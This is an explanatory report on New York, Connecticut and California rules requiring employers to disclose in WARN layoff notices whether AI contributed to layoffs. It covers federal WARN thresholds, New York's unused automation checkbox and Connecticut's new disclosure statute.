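# State Rules in New York, Connecticut and California on Disclosing AI-Related Layoffs

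## What Newsweek reported and how US layoff notices work

New York, Connecticut and California have rules requiring employers to disclose when artificial intelligence (AI) is a reason for a large layoff. In all three states, employers must include the disclosure in a notice they already had to send before such a layoff under a 1988 federal law or a similar state law. New York's rule has been in force since 2025 and Connecticut's since October 2026. California's governor signed its rule in September 2026, and it takes effect in 2027.

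Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, published by Newsweek on 3 December 2026, describes the three rules as changes to existing law that force employers to be more open about AI's part in layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, was sceptical. He told her that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." The checkbox is part of New York's rule, and no employer used it to report AI as a reason for layoffs in its first year.

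The headline overstates the rules, because an employer whose layoff is too small to require a notice doesn't have to disclose anything, and an employer that does send one decides for itself whether AI was a reason. Two details in the report are also wrong. Giella writes that New York updated its layoff-notice act, but National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) describes a change to the system employers use to file notices, and the act itself did not change. She also writes that Connecticut employers must issue notices "to evaluate" whether job cuts are connected to AI, but according to the law firm Paul Hastings, the Connecticut act adds a statement about this to a notice that federal law already required.

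### The federal WARN Act

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs and closures. The written notice is usually called a "WARN notice".

Members of Congress introduced the first federal bills on layoff notice in 1973, according to Collins (2012) in *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, a Congressional Research Service report. Congress passed the WARN Act fifteen years later. In May 1988 President Ronald Reagan vetoed a trade bill that he otherwise favoured because it contained a plant-closing provision. Senator Howard Metzenbaum then introduced the provision on its own. The Senate approved it on 6 July and the House a week later, according to the record of a later Senate hearing. Reagan let it become law in August without signing it.

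According to the Los Angeles Times' *President Won't Veto Plant-Closing Measure* (1988), Reagan believed that employers should give as much notice as possible out of compassion, but that the federal government should not require it and would discourage investment by doing so. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicted that the rules would make some businesses close early. Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate for president that year, got applause day after day for asking why anyone would deny workers 60 days to prepare for a new job.

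The purpose stated in the Labor Department's regulations is close to Dukakis's argument. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), notice gives workers and their families time to adjust, look for other jobs and, if necessary, retrain. The Act does not pay for retraining itself, but the state also gets a notice so that it can provide what officials call rapid response: career counselling, help with job searches, training, and access to unemployment insurance.

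### Which layoffs need a notice

The duty falls on businesses with 100 or more full-time workers. Non-profit organisations count as businesses here, and ordinary government agencies do not. "Part-time" has an unusual meaning in the U.S. Congress' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*: it includes anyone who has worked for the employer for fewer than six of the past twelve months, even at full hours. (A business also qualifies if it has 100 or more workers of any kind who together put in at least 4,000 hours a week, leaving out overtime.)

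A covered employer owes notice for three kinds of event:

- closing a site, or a unit within a site, at a cost of 50 or more jobs;
- laying off 50 to 499 workers who make up at least 33% of the site's workforce;
- laying off 500 or more workers at a site, whatever their share of the workforce.

The counts leave out part-time workers and cover a single site over 30 days. A company that lays off 300 people at an office of 1,000 has cut 30% of the workforce there and does not have to give federal notice, but it would have to if the office had 900 people, because 300 would then be just over 33%. A company that cuts 40 jobs at each of ten separate offices does not have to give notice either, even though 400 people lose their jobs, because no office reaches the minimum.

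The threshold for notice is lower for closures than for layoffs, which could matter a good deal for automation. Under the regulations, a "unit" can be a distinct work function within a site, and it counts as closed once its work has effectively stopped, even if a few people stay on. So an insurer that replaces a 60-person claims team with software may well owe notice, even if the team is a small part of a large office. If the insurer instead cuts jobs across several teams that all keep working, it owes notice only if the cuts meet the tests for a layoff.

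To determine whether an employer must give notice, the Act adds together smaller rounds of job losses at one site over 90 days, unless the employer shows that they had separate and distinct causes. Job losses include only terminations, layoffs of more than six months, and cuts of more than half in a worker's hours in each month of a six-month period. Resignations and retirements do not count, so a company can automate a job, wait for the people who do it to leave, not replace them, and stay below the thresholds. A contractor's staff do not count towards the client's total either. If a bank drops an outsourced call centre because a chatbot now takes the calls, any duty to give notice lies with the call-centre company.

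### What the notice has to contain

An employer must give notice at least 60 calendar days before the layoffs to the workers' union (or each affected worker, if there is no union), the state's office for dislocated workers, and the chief elected official of the local government. The contents of the notice vary by recipient.

| Item | Union | Worker without a union | State and local government |
|---|---|---|---|
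| Name and address of the site | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company contact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the action is permanent, and whether the whole plant will close | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dates | First separation and schedule | Start of the layoff and the worker's own date | First separation and schedule |
| Jobs affected | Titles and names of the workers | No | Titles and number of workers in each |
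| Whether senior workers may take the jobs of junior ones | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unions involved | No | No | Yes |
| Reason for the layoff | No | No | No |

Governments may get even less information, because the regulations allow an employer to send them a shorter notice with only the site, a contact, the date of the first layoffs and the number of workers, as long as it keeps the other details on hand.

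The Department of Labor wrote this list because the Act requires written notice but leaves its contents open. Employers had complained that the Department's draft demanded too much and would expose them to lawsuits over technicalities. In *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)* (1989), the Department replied that each party needed enough information to help the workers find jobs or training, and that it had kept the items "to a minimum". By that standard, there is little reason to require employers to explain a layoff, since a job centre can arrange interviews for fifty clerks without knowing why they were let go. This is harder to defend if employers everywhere are automating clerical work, because the clerks may then need help changing occupations more than help finding another clerical job.

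The cause of a layoff matters under federal law in some cases. An employer may give less than 60 days' notice if it could not reasonably have foreseen the circumstances, if a natural disaster struck, or, for closings only, if it was seeking money or business that it would have lost by giving a public warning. It must then briefly explain why the notice is short. The cause could also affect benefits. Collins noted in 2012 that workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition might qualify for a separate programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance. These rules do not require an employer to explain an ordinary layoff made with full notice.

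No federal agency checks the notices, so workers, unions and local governments have to sue to enforce the Act. A court can award each worker back pay and benefits for up to 60 days. An employer that fails to notify the local government also faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, which it can avoid by paying the workers promptly. Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* (2025) quotes Representative Emilia Sykes, an Ohio Democrat who wants a stricter law, as saying that the Act "has no teeth". It also cites an analysis of notices in Alabama since 1998, in which most employers had given less than the required 60 days. National figures on compliance are hard to find, so it is unclear how typical Alabama is.

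### How states add to the federal Act

The federal Act sets minimum requirements, and states may require longer notice, cover smaller employers or ask for more information. State laws that do this are called state WARN laws, or "mini-WARN" acts. Where federal and state notice periods both apply, they run at the same time. *The Rapid Expansion of Mini-WARN Acts* (2025), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, lists fifteen states that had such a law at the end of 2025, including New York and California. Connecticut is not on the list, so its AI rule attaches to the federal notice.

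The differences affect who is told about a layoff. New York requires 90 days' notice and covers employers with as few as 50 workers. Iowa's law covers employers with as few as 25 workers, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Avoiding Costly WARN Act Missteps in an Era of Economic Uncertainty* (2026). California's WARN law, Cal/WARN, applies to workplaces with 75 or more people and has no percentage test. Its threshold is 50 layoffs within 30 days, according to *SB 951* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the AI bill. The company that cut 300 of its 1,000 jobs and owed no federal notice would have to give notice in California.

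States had also begun to require information in the notice beyond dates and job titles, so adding a line about AI was a modest step. A California law passed in 2025, for example, requires employers to include information on retraining and food assistance.

### Why the question about AI went into this notice

When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the first of the three rules in January 2025, nobody had a good count of the workers AI was replacing. The evidence was largely anecdotal, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025). The WARN notice was a convenient place to start collecting data because employers already had to send it to the state's labour department before the layoffs, and often had to list the occupations affected. Hochul could add a question about AI by executive action, without a new statute. Bloomberg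 Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) called the added checkbox a minimal change.

California's enacted law also puts the duty to disclose AI-related layoffs in the state's existing layoff notice law, Cal/WARN. An earlier version of the bill, SB 951, would have created a separate notice for layoffs caused by AI, with its own definitions of employer and worker. The Assembly committee warned that this would cause confusion. For example, a community college district might have had to send one kind of notice to its independent contractors and another to its employees over the same automation. The committee proposed moving the duty into Cal/WARN instead.

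The new question covers only layoffs that already require a notice. Bloomberg Government points out that these are a fraction of all layoffs, since the federal Act does not cover small employers or small cuts. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal group that hears from laid-off workers, told the publication that Congress wrote the Act for plants with a couple of thousand workers, and that it suits scattered and remote workforces badly. He hears many complaints about missing notices from remote workers and people in the technology industry. AI-related job cuts are prominent in that industry, so the new question may miss layoffs it is meant to record.

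### Warning workers and collecting data

Supporters of disclosure want to warn and help workers and to collect data for policymakers. Eloise Gómez Reyes, the California senator who wrote SB 951, makes both arguments in the committee's analysis. She says that notice gives workers and the state time to prepare, and that the state can gather information on job losses it now learns about too late. Long Island Business News reported that Hochul had similar aims in New York: to support workers displaced by AI and to understand the technology's effects "through real data".

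The first aim is easy to overstate, because workers already learn from a WARN notice that they are losing their jobs and when, whether or not it mentions AI. A line about AI can add the reason, which is useful only to someone who sees it and can act on it. A bookkeeper who learns that software is taking over the bookkeeping might retrain instead of applying for the same job elsewhere, and a state agency might offer different courses. For that, the disclosure has to reach the worker or the agency in time and include some detail about which work the employer is automating, which a "yes" on a form does not provide.

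The second aim requires more of employers. A count of AI layoffs is only as reliable as employers' answers, which usually nobody is in a position to check. Employers also need to mean the same thing by their answers, which depends on each rule's test of cause, the wording that decides whether a layoff counts as due to AI. Connecticut's test is whether the layoffs are "related to" the employer's use of AI or another technological change. California's is whether AI or other automation replacing jobs caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part". A company that cuts 200 jobs because sales are down, and then gives some of the remaining work to an AI system, could reasonably answer yes to Connecticut's question and no to California's.

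## New York's layoff form asks about automation

New York's rule is a question on the online form employers use to notify the state's Department of Labor of a coming layoff. The state has not published a test for whether AI caused a layoff, so each employer has to decide how large a part AI must have played to count.

### How the question got onto the form

Hochul announced the plan on 14 January 2025 with her State of the State address, the governor's annual policy speech. She did not intend the plan to slow AI. In the same address she forecast that AI would bring the state $320 billion in economic growth by 2038, and New York was already backing a $400 million AI consortium. A more aggressive proposal, a "robot tax" bill, had made no progress.

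The labor commissioner, Roberta Reardon, told Bloomberg Government that the department badly needed the data and could use it to advise workers on training in fields that AI was entering. She liked that it would be "coming from the employer, not just somebody making it up." Employers know best why they are cutting jobs, though they may also have the most reason not to disclose it.

Reardon conceded that an AI-related layoff would be hard to define. Hochul planned to direct the department to amend its regulations under the New York WARN Act, according to Clark and Foreman in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*, a note from the employment law firm Littler. The amendments would have been a natural place to attempt a definition, because regulations have legal force and usually define their terms. But the change that reached employers in March 2025 was a new question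 on the form, with no definition of AI or automation.

Changing a form is quick, and the department added the question about two months after the speech, with very little publicity. TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are* reports that no major outlet covered the change until Bloomberg did in June. The drawback of changing only the form is that employers have no statute, committee report or court decision to consult when they are unsure what the question means.

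### What employers see on the form

The form has a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation". An employer that ticks it must then specify the technology involved on another screen. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) lists AI and robotic processes among the choices, and Entrepreneur describes a menu with options such as AI and robots.

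So an insurer that replaces claims clerks with a chatbot should tick the box and then choose AI, and a factory that replaces welders with robots should tick it and choose robots. Employers that leave the box empty don't see the screen that mentions AI.

It is less clear how strong the link between the technology and the layoff has to be. According to National Law Review, the form asks whether technology "contributed to" the layoffs. Gutstein and Uddin write that it asks whether the job losses are "related to" technology, while TheWrap uses the phrase "due to". Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* describes AI as one option in a list of reasons that employers must choose from.

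These versions can lead to different answers. Suppose a company lays off 100 people, mostly because sales have fallen, but a chatbot has taken over the work of 20 of them. Technology clearly contributed to the layoff and is related to it, but whether the layoff is "due to" technology is debatable. A manager choosing the best fit from a list of reasons would probably pick the economic one.

If the company ticked the box, the state would learn that AI was involved in a layoff of 100 people, but not that AI had replaced 20 of them, because the follow-up question is only about the kind of technology. Anyone using the notices to count jobs lost to AI would have to include all 100 or none.

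### Which layoffs need a New York notice

The question reaches more layoffs than it would on a federal notice, because New York sets its thresholds at about half the federal level.

| | Federal WARN Act | New York WARN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size of employer | 100 full-time workers | 50 full-time workers in the state |
| Closure | 50 jobs | 25 jobs |
| Layoff of at least a third of a site | 50 workers | 25 workers |
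| Layoff of any share of a site | 500 workers | 250 workers |
| Length of notice | 60 days | 90 days |

"A third" is 33% in both laws. The company in the earlier example owed no federal notice when it cut 300 of the 1,000 jobs at one office, but it would owe notice in New York because 300 is more than 250. At small sites the percentage matters more. An office of 75 people has to give notice if it lays off 25 of them, but an office of 80 does not, because 25 is only 31% of 80.

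According to Onwards HR's *New York State WARN Act*, a guide by a company that sells layoff software, an employer must also give notice if it moves all or nearly all of its operations at least 50 miles away and 25 full-time workers lose their jobs as a result. The guide also says remote workers can count towards the site where they are based. Deep cuts in hours and smaller rounds of job losses can count too, much as they do under federal law.

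New York layoff notices go to the affected workers and their representatives, the Department of Labor, the local workforce board, the chief local elected official, the school district, and the localities that provide police, fire and ambulance services to the site. The automation checkbox is on the form sent to the Department of Labor. It is unclear from accounts of the change whether workers also see the answer in their own notices, where it could help them decide whether to retrain.

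Even the lower thresholds leave out some of the layoffs that New Yorkers most readily blame on AI. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the state's nurses' union said Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had laid off 12 nurses as a direct result of an AI system. That is fewer than half the workers needed for a notice, so the hospital did not have to fill in the form unless it made other cuts at around the same time.

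### Whether employers have to answer

Lawyers disagree about whether the checkbox is mandatory. Gutstein and Uddin say it is. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote in National Law Review that employers may wonder whether it is optional, because the legislature did not amend the WARN Act. In December 2026, Michael Goldfarb, the employment lawyer who spoke to Giella, still wanted guidance on the question.

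The state's regulations somewhat support the stricter reading. *Service of notice*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires an employer to file its notice with the commissioner electronically, in the manner she sets. Someone with authority to bind the employer must sign the notice and attest that all the information in it is true. An employer that knows it is replacing workers with software, and signs a form giving only another reason, is at least taking a risk.

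An employer could reply that a rule about how to file a notice does not let the department add to what the notice must contain. It could also argue that leaving the box empty was not a false statement. Employers cannot use the box to answer "no", so an empty one could mean that technology played no part, that the employer wasn't sure, or that nobody thought about it. The person who signs attests to the truth of the information the employer provided, and an employer that left the box empty arguably provided no information about automation.

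The labor law's section on fines, published as the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty*, has the same gap. It allows up to $500 a day against an employer that fails to give notice, but does not mention one that gives notice on time and leaves out a reason. To fine such an employer, the department would have to argue that a notice with a false or missing answer is not a proper notice. The fine would also be small. A matching regulation, the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Civil penalty*, applies the $500 a day to the whole layoff rather than to each worker, and exempts an employer that pays its workers what it owes them under the Act.

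Back pay is a larger threat, since an employer that violates the Act can owe each worker up to 60 days of pay and benefits. But that liability is also for failing to give proper notice, and a court seems unlikely to award two months' pay to workers who had their full 90 days' warning because their employer left a box on a state form blank. The commissioner may also reduce a fine if the employer acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was following the law, according to FindLaw's *Civil penalty*. As long as the department leaves "automation" undefined, almost any employer could make that case.

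The safest reading for an employer is that it must answer the automation question truthfully, but a false or missing answer carries no penalty of its own.

### The results so far

The department first reported results publicly in October 2025, seven months after it added the question. A spokesperson, Christine Buttigieg, said no employer had yet cited AI as a reason for layoffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025).

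Government Technology reported fuller figures in early 2026. In nearly a year, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers, and none listed AI. Employers filed between four and five notices each on average. The number of employers is a better basis for judging the result than the number of notices, because a company that files five notices has probably decided only once how to answer.

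The count of zero also covers automation other than AI. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026), published on 11 February, reports that no company cited AI or automation, and National Law Review's article from May is just as broad. If that is right, no employer in New York attributed layoffs to robots, self-checkout machines or ordinary office software either.

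Later reports do not seem to add new data. National Law Review gives the February figure of "more than 160" companies. Giella wrote in December 2026 that no notice had cited AI "in the year since New York made the change", although the change was by then 21 months old. The published counts therefore run from March 2025 to about February 2026. Newer counts would be useful because employers across the country cited AI for more than twice as many job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025.

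HR Grapevine names Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the companies that filed the form without choosing technology as a reason. All three had talked publicly about adopting AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in a memo that efficiency gains from AI would "reduce our total corporate workforce", according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. Bloomberg Government counted Goldman Sachs among a few companies that had announced layoffs or slower hiring while praising the savings from AI.

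The evidence doesn't show that these companies told investors one thing and the state another. Jassy's memo was about the whole company over the coming years, while a New York notice covers particular jobs at a particular site. Amazon could expect AI to shrink its workforce and still have closed a New York office for some other reason. To show a contradiction, someone would need to know what work the laid-off New Yorkers did and who or what does it now.

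### Why no employer ticked the box

According to National Law Review, either AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or it is and businesses are not reporting it. Both could be partly true. If only a few of the 162 employers had laid people off because of technology, a few evasive or careless answers would be enough to bring the reported total to zero.

If each of the 162 employers had a 5% chance of having technology among its reasons, and every employer with such a reason reported it, the chance of seeing no ticked boxes would be 0.95 to the power of 162, or about 1 in 4,000. With a 2% chance per employer, it would be about 1 in 26. So if employers understood the question and answered honestly, technology was probably a reason for fewer than one in fifty of them.

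That is believable for AI alone, because the count begins in March 2025, when many companies were still trying the technology out. The reasons employers gave include bankruptcy, the sale of the business, relocation and the end of a contract, and it would be hard to fake a bankruptcy to hide layoffs caused by AI.

AI may also be removing jobs without triggering a notice. Molly Kinder co-chairs the FutureWorks Commission, which Hochul set up to advise her on AI and work. She expects office jobs to disappear one or two at a time, rather than all at once as when a factory closes, according to *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women* (LaMantia, 2026). Consistent with this, the Department of Labor projects that office and administrative work in New York will shrink by about 0.6% a year through 2034. At that rate, an office with 200 clerks would lose about one a year, which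 it could do by not replacing someone who retires.

It is harder to believe that none of the layoffs resulted from technology of any kind. Companies were automating warehouses, bank branches and back offices long before chatbots, and at least a few of the 162 employers with large layoffs probably eliminated jobs this way. Yet none of them ticked a box as broad as "technological innovation or automation", which is the best reason to suspect that some employers did not report layoffs they should have attributed to it.

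Employers that didn't report automation on the form weren't necessarily being dishonest. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supports disclosure through layoff notices, asked before the rule began how anyone could "point to a single job" and say that AI, rather than market conditions, had caused its loss. Companies often cut jobs for several reasons at once. Some do so to pay for investment in AI, or because they expect AI to do the work later. According to Gutstein and Uddin, the follow-up question is about which technologies the employer "implemented". A company cutting staff before it installs a system could reasonably think the question doesn't apply to its layoff.

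The form can miss AI's role in layoffs when work is outsourced. If a bank replaces a call-centre company with a chatbot, the company would truthfully give the loss of a contract as its reason for layoffs, and might not even know about the chatbot. Some New York employers gave the end of a contract as their reason, so AI could have led to some of those layoffs even if every employer answered correctly.

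The form's vague wording explains less of the result than lawyers suggest. The department has not defined the form's terms. A lawyer in *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, from the human resources association SHRM, pointed out early that the plan gave no guidance on how employers should present the information. But vague wording ought to cause mistakes in both directions. "Technological innovation" could cover a new payroll system, and a cautious employer might tick the box to be safe. If 162 employers were confused and none ticked it, they must have had some reason to prefer leaving it empty.

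The likely reason is that answering "yes" can hurt a company and doesn't benefit it. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs Onwards HR, told Bloomberg that blaming a layoff on AI carried "real reputational risk" (reprinted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). Her customers are employers planning layoffs, so she is well placed to know what worries them. Bloomberg Government also reported that businesses had been reluctant to attribute layoffs to AI because they feared a public backlash. No company has ticked the box yet, so the first large one to do so can expect news coverage, which probably adds to the pressure.

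Some companies do publicly link job cuts to AI. Oracle told investors in its annual report that its use of AI had led to "reductions to our workforce", according to Tech.co. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, suggested in October 2025 that executives were becoming more willing to attribute layoffs to AI because they needed to justify what they had spent on it. Fear of publicity is therefore a weaker explanation for companies' silence in general, but it may still affect how they answer this form. Shareholders may reward a company that says AI is saving it money, but a state labor department won't, and the company's workers and local officials may be angry.

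There is less evidence that employers fear lawsuits. Workers can sue over a missing notice and recover their legal fees, but an employer that ticks the box does not admit to breaking any law. The state also cannot use the answer to stop the layoff, because neither the commissioner nor a court may block one under the Act (FindLaw, *Violation; liability*). Lawyers do see some risk in the question, and Gutstein and Uddin advise employers to document how they decide on job cuts, partly to limit their legal exposure. Such records would protect an employer whichever way it answers.

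Before the rule began, Michael Jakowsky of the law firm Jackson Lewis told Bloomberg Government that New York had one of the most thorough teams in the country for reviewing WARN notices, and that its staff often contacted employers for more information and sometimes audited them. His colleague Felice Ekelman thought this scrutiny could discourage a company from concealing AI's role by citing a harmless-sounding reason such as cost-cutting, because the department could presumably interview the workers.

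If the department has done this, it has not publicized it. Neither Buttigieg's statement nor the later reports of the first year mention the department auditing an unchecked box, interviewing laid-off workers about AI, or issuing a fine. Its staff may well be checking what they have always checked, such as whether an employer gave enough notice to enough people. The law includes standards for judging notice, but the staff have no written standard for deciding whether a layoff counts as "automation".

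Most plausibly, technology was an important and obvious cause of only a few of these layoffs, and those employers saw no reason to volunteer it. The department could check this without a new law by picking thirty of the 162 employers, asking some of the people they laid off what has happened to their work, and comparing the answers with the forms. Until someone does this, the count of zero is weak evidence that AI is not eliminating New Yorkers' jobs, and better evidence that employers will not report AI on a form that lets them leave the question blank.

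### Proposals to change the rule

Senator Jeremy Cooney introduced a bill in January 2026 that would put the question into the WARN Act itself. The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act* (2026) would require every notice to state whether the job losses result "in whole or in part" from AI, automation or machine-based processes that have replaced workers or materially changed their duties. If the employer knows, it would also have to estimate the percentage of positions affected and briefly describe the technology.

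This would fix several of the form's weaknesses. An employer would have to include the statement and could no longer leave the question unanswered. The words "in part" would make clear that AI doesn't have to be the main reason. The company that laid off 100 people and replaced 20 of them with a chatbot would have to disclose this and put the share at about 20%. The department would publish quarterly summaries and run a two-year pilot to evaluate, among other things, whether employers were complying and the data were accurate.

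However, Cooney's bill does not define AI or add a penalty for a false answer. The words "to the extent known" would also make the estimate easy to avoid. The bill should produce some "yes" answers if employers are leaving the box empty out of confusion. But if they are leaving it empty because a "yes" looks bad and nobody checks, the bill would help mainly by making them put a "no" in writing.

Another bill from early 2026, the automation displacement protection act, has much heavier penalties. According to National Law Review, employers with 50 or more full-time workers in the state would have to give notice before automation eliminates jobs, or cuts total workforce hours by a quarter or more, within a year. They would have to describe the tasks they were automating and name the AI system's supplier. Affected workers would get a 90-day transition period with continued work, equivalent wages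 or retraining. A wilful violation could carry a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, twenty times the state's current maximum for a missing notice, and an employer could lose access to state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years.

Its test of cause is whether AI or other automation was responsible "in whole or in substantial part", the same phrase California uses. That is narrower than the wording in Cooney's bill, and the company with the chatbot could argue that 20 jobs out of 100 were not a substantial part of its layoff. With that much money at stake, employers would have good reason to argue this.

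The legislature has passed neither of these bills. In 2026 it passed a separate bill for annual company reports on AI and jobs. In the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the bill's sponsors urged Hochul to sign it.

Hochul is due to present her next proposals in her State of the State address in January 2027. The FutureWorks Commission was still preparing its recommendations for her at the start of October, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (Browne, 2026). In August she said her policies would help workers learn to use AI in their jobs or train for industries less exposed to it, such as healthcare, but she did not mention changing the form.

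## Connecticut's notice to its Labor Department

Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut statute has required any employer that sends the state's Labor Department a federal WARN notice to also tell it whether the job losses are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change". Employers must answer even if the answer is no, whereas in New York they can leave a box empty. But the question covers so many kinds of technology that a "yes" won't reveal much, and the statute sets no penalty for a false or missing answer.

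### How the question became law

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), also known as Public Act 26-15 or the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, addresses the disclosure of AI-related layoffs in two sentences of its 74 pages. Most of the act deals with other subjects, such as companion chatbots and children's social media feeds. From October 2027, it will also require employers to notify applicants and workers before an automated tool plays a substantial part in a decision to hire, discipline or dismiss them.

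Legislators introduced the act as Senate Bill 5 on 4 February 2026, and it crossed from one chamber to the other on 21 April, according to BillTrack50's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The legislature adopted it on 1 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker monitoring regulation in Act Concerning Online Safety (Public Act 26-15)* (2026). Governor Ned Lamont approved it on 27 May, according to the act, although Giella writes that he signed it in June. Giella quotes Lamont as saying that states could "no longer wait for Washington, D.C., to do the right thing". However, the layoff question applies only to employers that send a notice under the federal Act.

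The General Law Committee, which handled the bill, explained in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) that the question would "gather additional information relevant to policymaking". According to a disclaimer in the report, it does not represent the legislature's intent, so a court would probably give it little weight. The committee's explanation does not mention warning workers or helping them retrain. The act deals with training separately. From January 2027, the Labor Department must tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits about a new online AI academy, regardless of why they lost their jobs.

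In *March 4, 2026 General Law Committee, SB 5*, the state's labor commissioner, Danté Bartolomeo (2026), asked legislators only to make sure that the layoff question would not add to her department's costs. She was more worried about a plan for the department to run a research hub on AI and the workforce, which she said would require hiring an economist and an analyst. The final act assigns the research to an institute at the University of Connecticut instead. The department will collect the employers' answers, and the institute will advise on what the state should do with such data.

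Business groups mostly objected to parts of the bill other than the layoff question. Chris Davis of the Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA) testified that the bill's regulations were duplicative and burdensome. He asked the committee to narrow several definitions and exempt small businesses, but the committee's summary of his testimony includes no complaint about the layoff question. Groups representing telecommunications companies and staffing agencies concentrated on the rules for automated hiring tools. Davis also concentrated on those rules after the bill passed, in CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*. CBIA's guide for employers, *AI Responsibility and Transparency Act*, describes the layoff question in much the same words as the statute. The question takes one line to answer and carries no penalty, so employers had little reason to fight it.

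### What an employer has to disclose

The duty is only to disclose, so on a natural reading a one-word answer is enough. An employer does not have to study what caused the layoffs, write up its findings, name the technology, list the occupations affected or estimate how many of the jobs AI has taken over.

The labor commissioner may prescribe the "form and manner" of the disclosure. She could presumably provide separate boxes for AI and for other technology, which would make the answers far more useful. Asking how many jobs AI had replaced would be riskier, because the act requires employers to disclose "whether" the layoffs are related to technology, and an employer could object that this doesn't include the number of jobs.

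Connecticut has no WARN law of its own, so the federal thresholds determine which employers have to answer its question about AI. The company in the earlier example that cut 300 of 1,000 jobs at one office would not have to give notice in Connecticut, so it would not have to answer. If Congress lowered the thresholds, more employers would automatically have to answer, because Connecticut's requirement applies to anyone who serves notice under the federal provision "as amended from time to time".

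The duty begins only when an employer "serves" a notice, so an employer that breaks federal law by sending none does not seem to violate Connecticut's provision. The question refers only to "layoffs", but National Law Review treats it as covering plant closings too. That is probably right, because the duty falls on every employer that serves a federal notice, and federal notices cover both.

### What counts as related to technology

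The provision uses the definition of AI from the section that creates the online academy. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, decisions or content, that can influence physical or virtual environments. This includes chatbots and models that forecast how many cashiers a shop will need on Saturday. A payroll program that only follows fixed rules probably falls outside the definition, since it doesn't infer anything.

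Employers will rarely need to decide whether a technology counts as AI, because they must give the same answer for "another technological change". The act does not define that phrase or limit it to recent inventions. Warehouse robots, self-checkout tills and payroll software could all justify a "yes". The committee's report used the narrower phrase "other developing technologies", which might exclude software that companies have been buying for thirty years. But the bill already had the broader wording in March, and legislators kept it.

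The act doesn't define "related to" either. Technology need not be the main reason for the layoffs, and arguably need not be a cause at all. Suppose two insurers merge and close whichever of their two claims offices has the older software. The merger caused the layoffs, but they are still related to technology. Lawyers have offered employers little help with such cases. Shipman & Goodwin, a Connecticut law firm, describes the test as whether layoffs are "AI- or tech-related", which doesn't clarify what "related" means.

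It is also unclear whose technology counts. The wording could cover only the employer's own use of AI or other new technology, or it could cover the employer's use of AI and technological change anywhere. The second reading is much broader and slightly more natural, since nobody "uses" a change. On that reading, a factory that makes parts for petrol engines would have to answer "yes" if it closed because carmakers were switching to electric motors, even if it had changed nothing in its own plant. So would a call-centre company that lost its contract to a client's chatbot, if it knew about the chatbot.

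Because the test is so loose, a truthful "no" is more informative than a "yes". It would mean that technology had almost nothing to do with the layoffs, whereas a "yes" could describe a chatbot that replaced 200 people or a merger in which one office had better software. But nobody has told employers what "related" means, so one that would rather answer "no" can choose a meaning that excludes its layoffs.

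### Who sees the answer

Only the department has to receive the employer's answer about AI. Federal law also requires the employer to notify the workers or their union and a local official, but those notices don't have to include the answer. Claims clerks who are replaced by software, for example, might not learn the reason from their notice, even if the company reported it to the state.

Whether the public can see an employer's answer may depend on how the employer submits it. WARN notices are public, and the Connecticut Department of Labor's *Connecticut Labor Market Information* page links to an online library of them. Paul Hastings reads the act as requiring the information in the WARN notice itself. But the act requires only that the employer disclose it to the department, so the commissioner could ask for it on a separate form.

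Reporters use these notices. In June 2026, before the new duty began, *100 workers at Bradley International Airport to be laid off in August* (Karashik, 2026) reported on a notice from G2 Secure Staff, an airport services company. G2 told the department that it would stop providing ground handling for Delta at the airport, which explained the layoffs even though federal law did not require a reason. If employers put their answers about AI in the same letters, reporters will see those too. If employers use a separate form, the department could leave the answers unpublished, since the provision doesn't require it to publish or even count them. Anyone who wanted to see them would then have to request them as public records.

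### What happens if an employer does not answer

The layoff provision has no penalty, although other parts of the act do. A company that breaks the rules on companion chatbots commits an unfair trade practice, which the attorney general can pursue. A developer of advanced AI that breaks the whistleblower rules can owe up to $1,000 per violation. The penalties for misusing automated hiring tools are in a section that covers only those tools.

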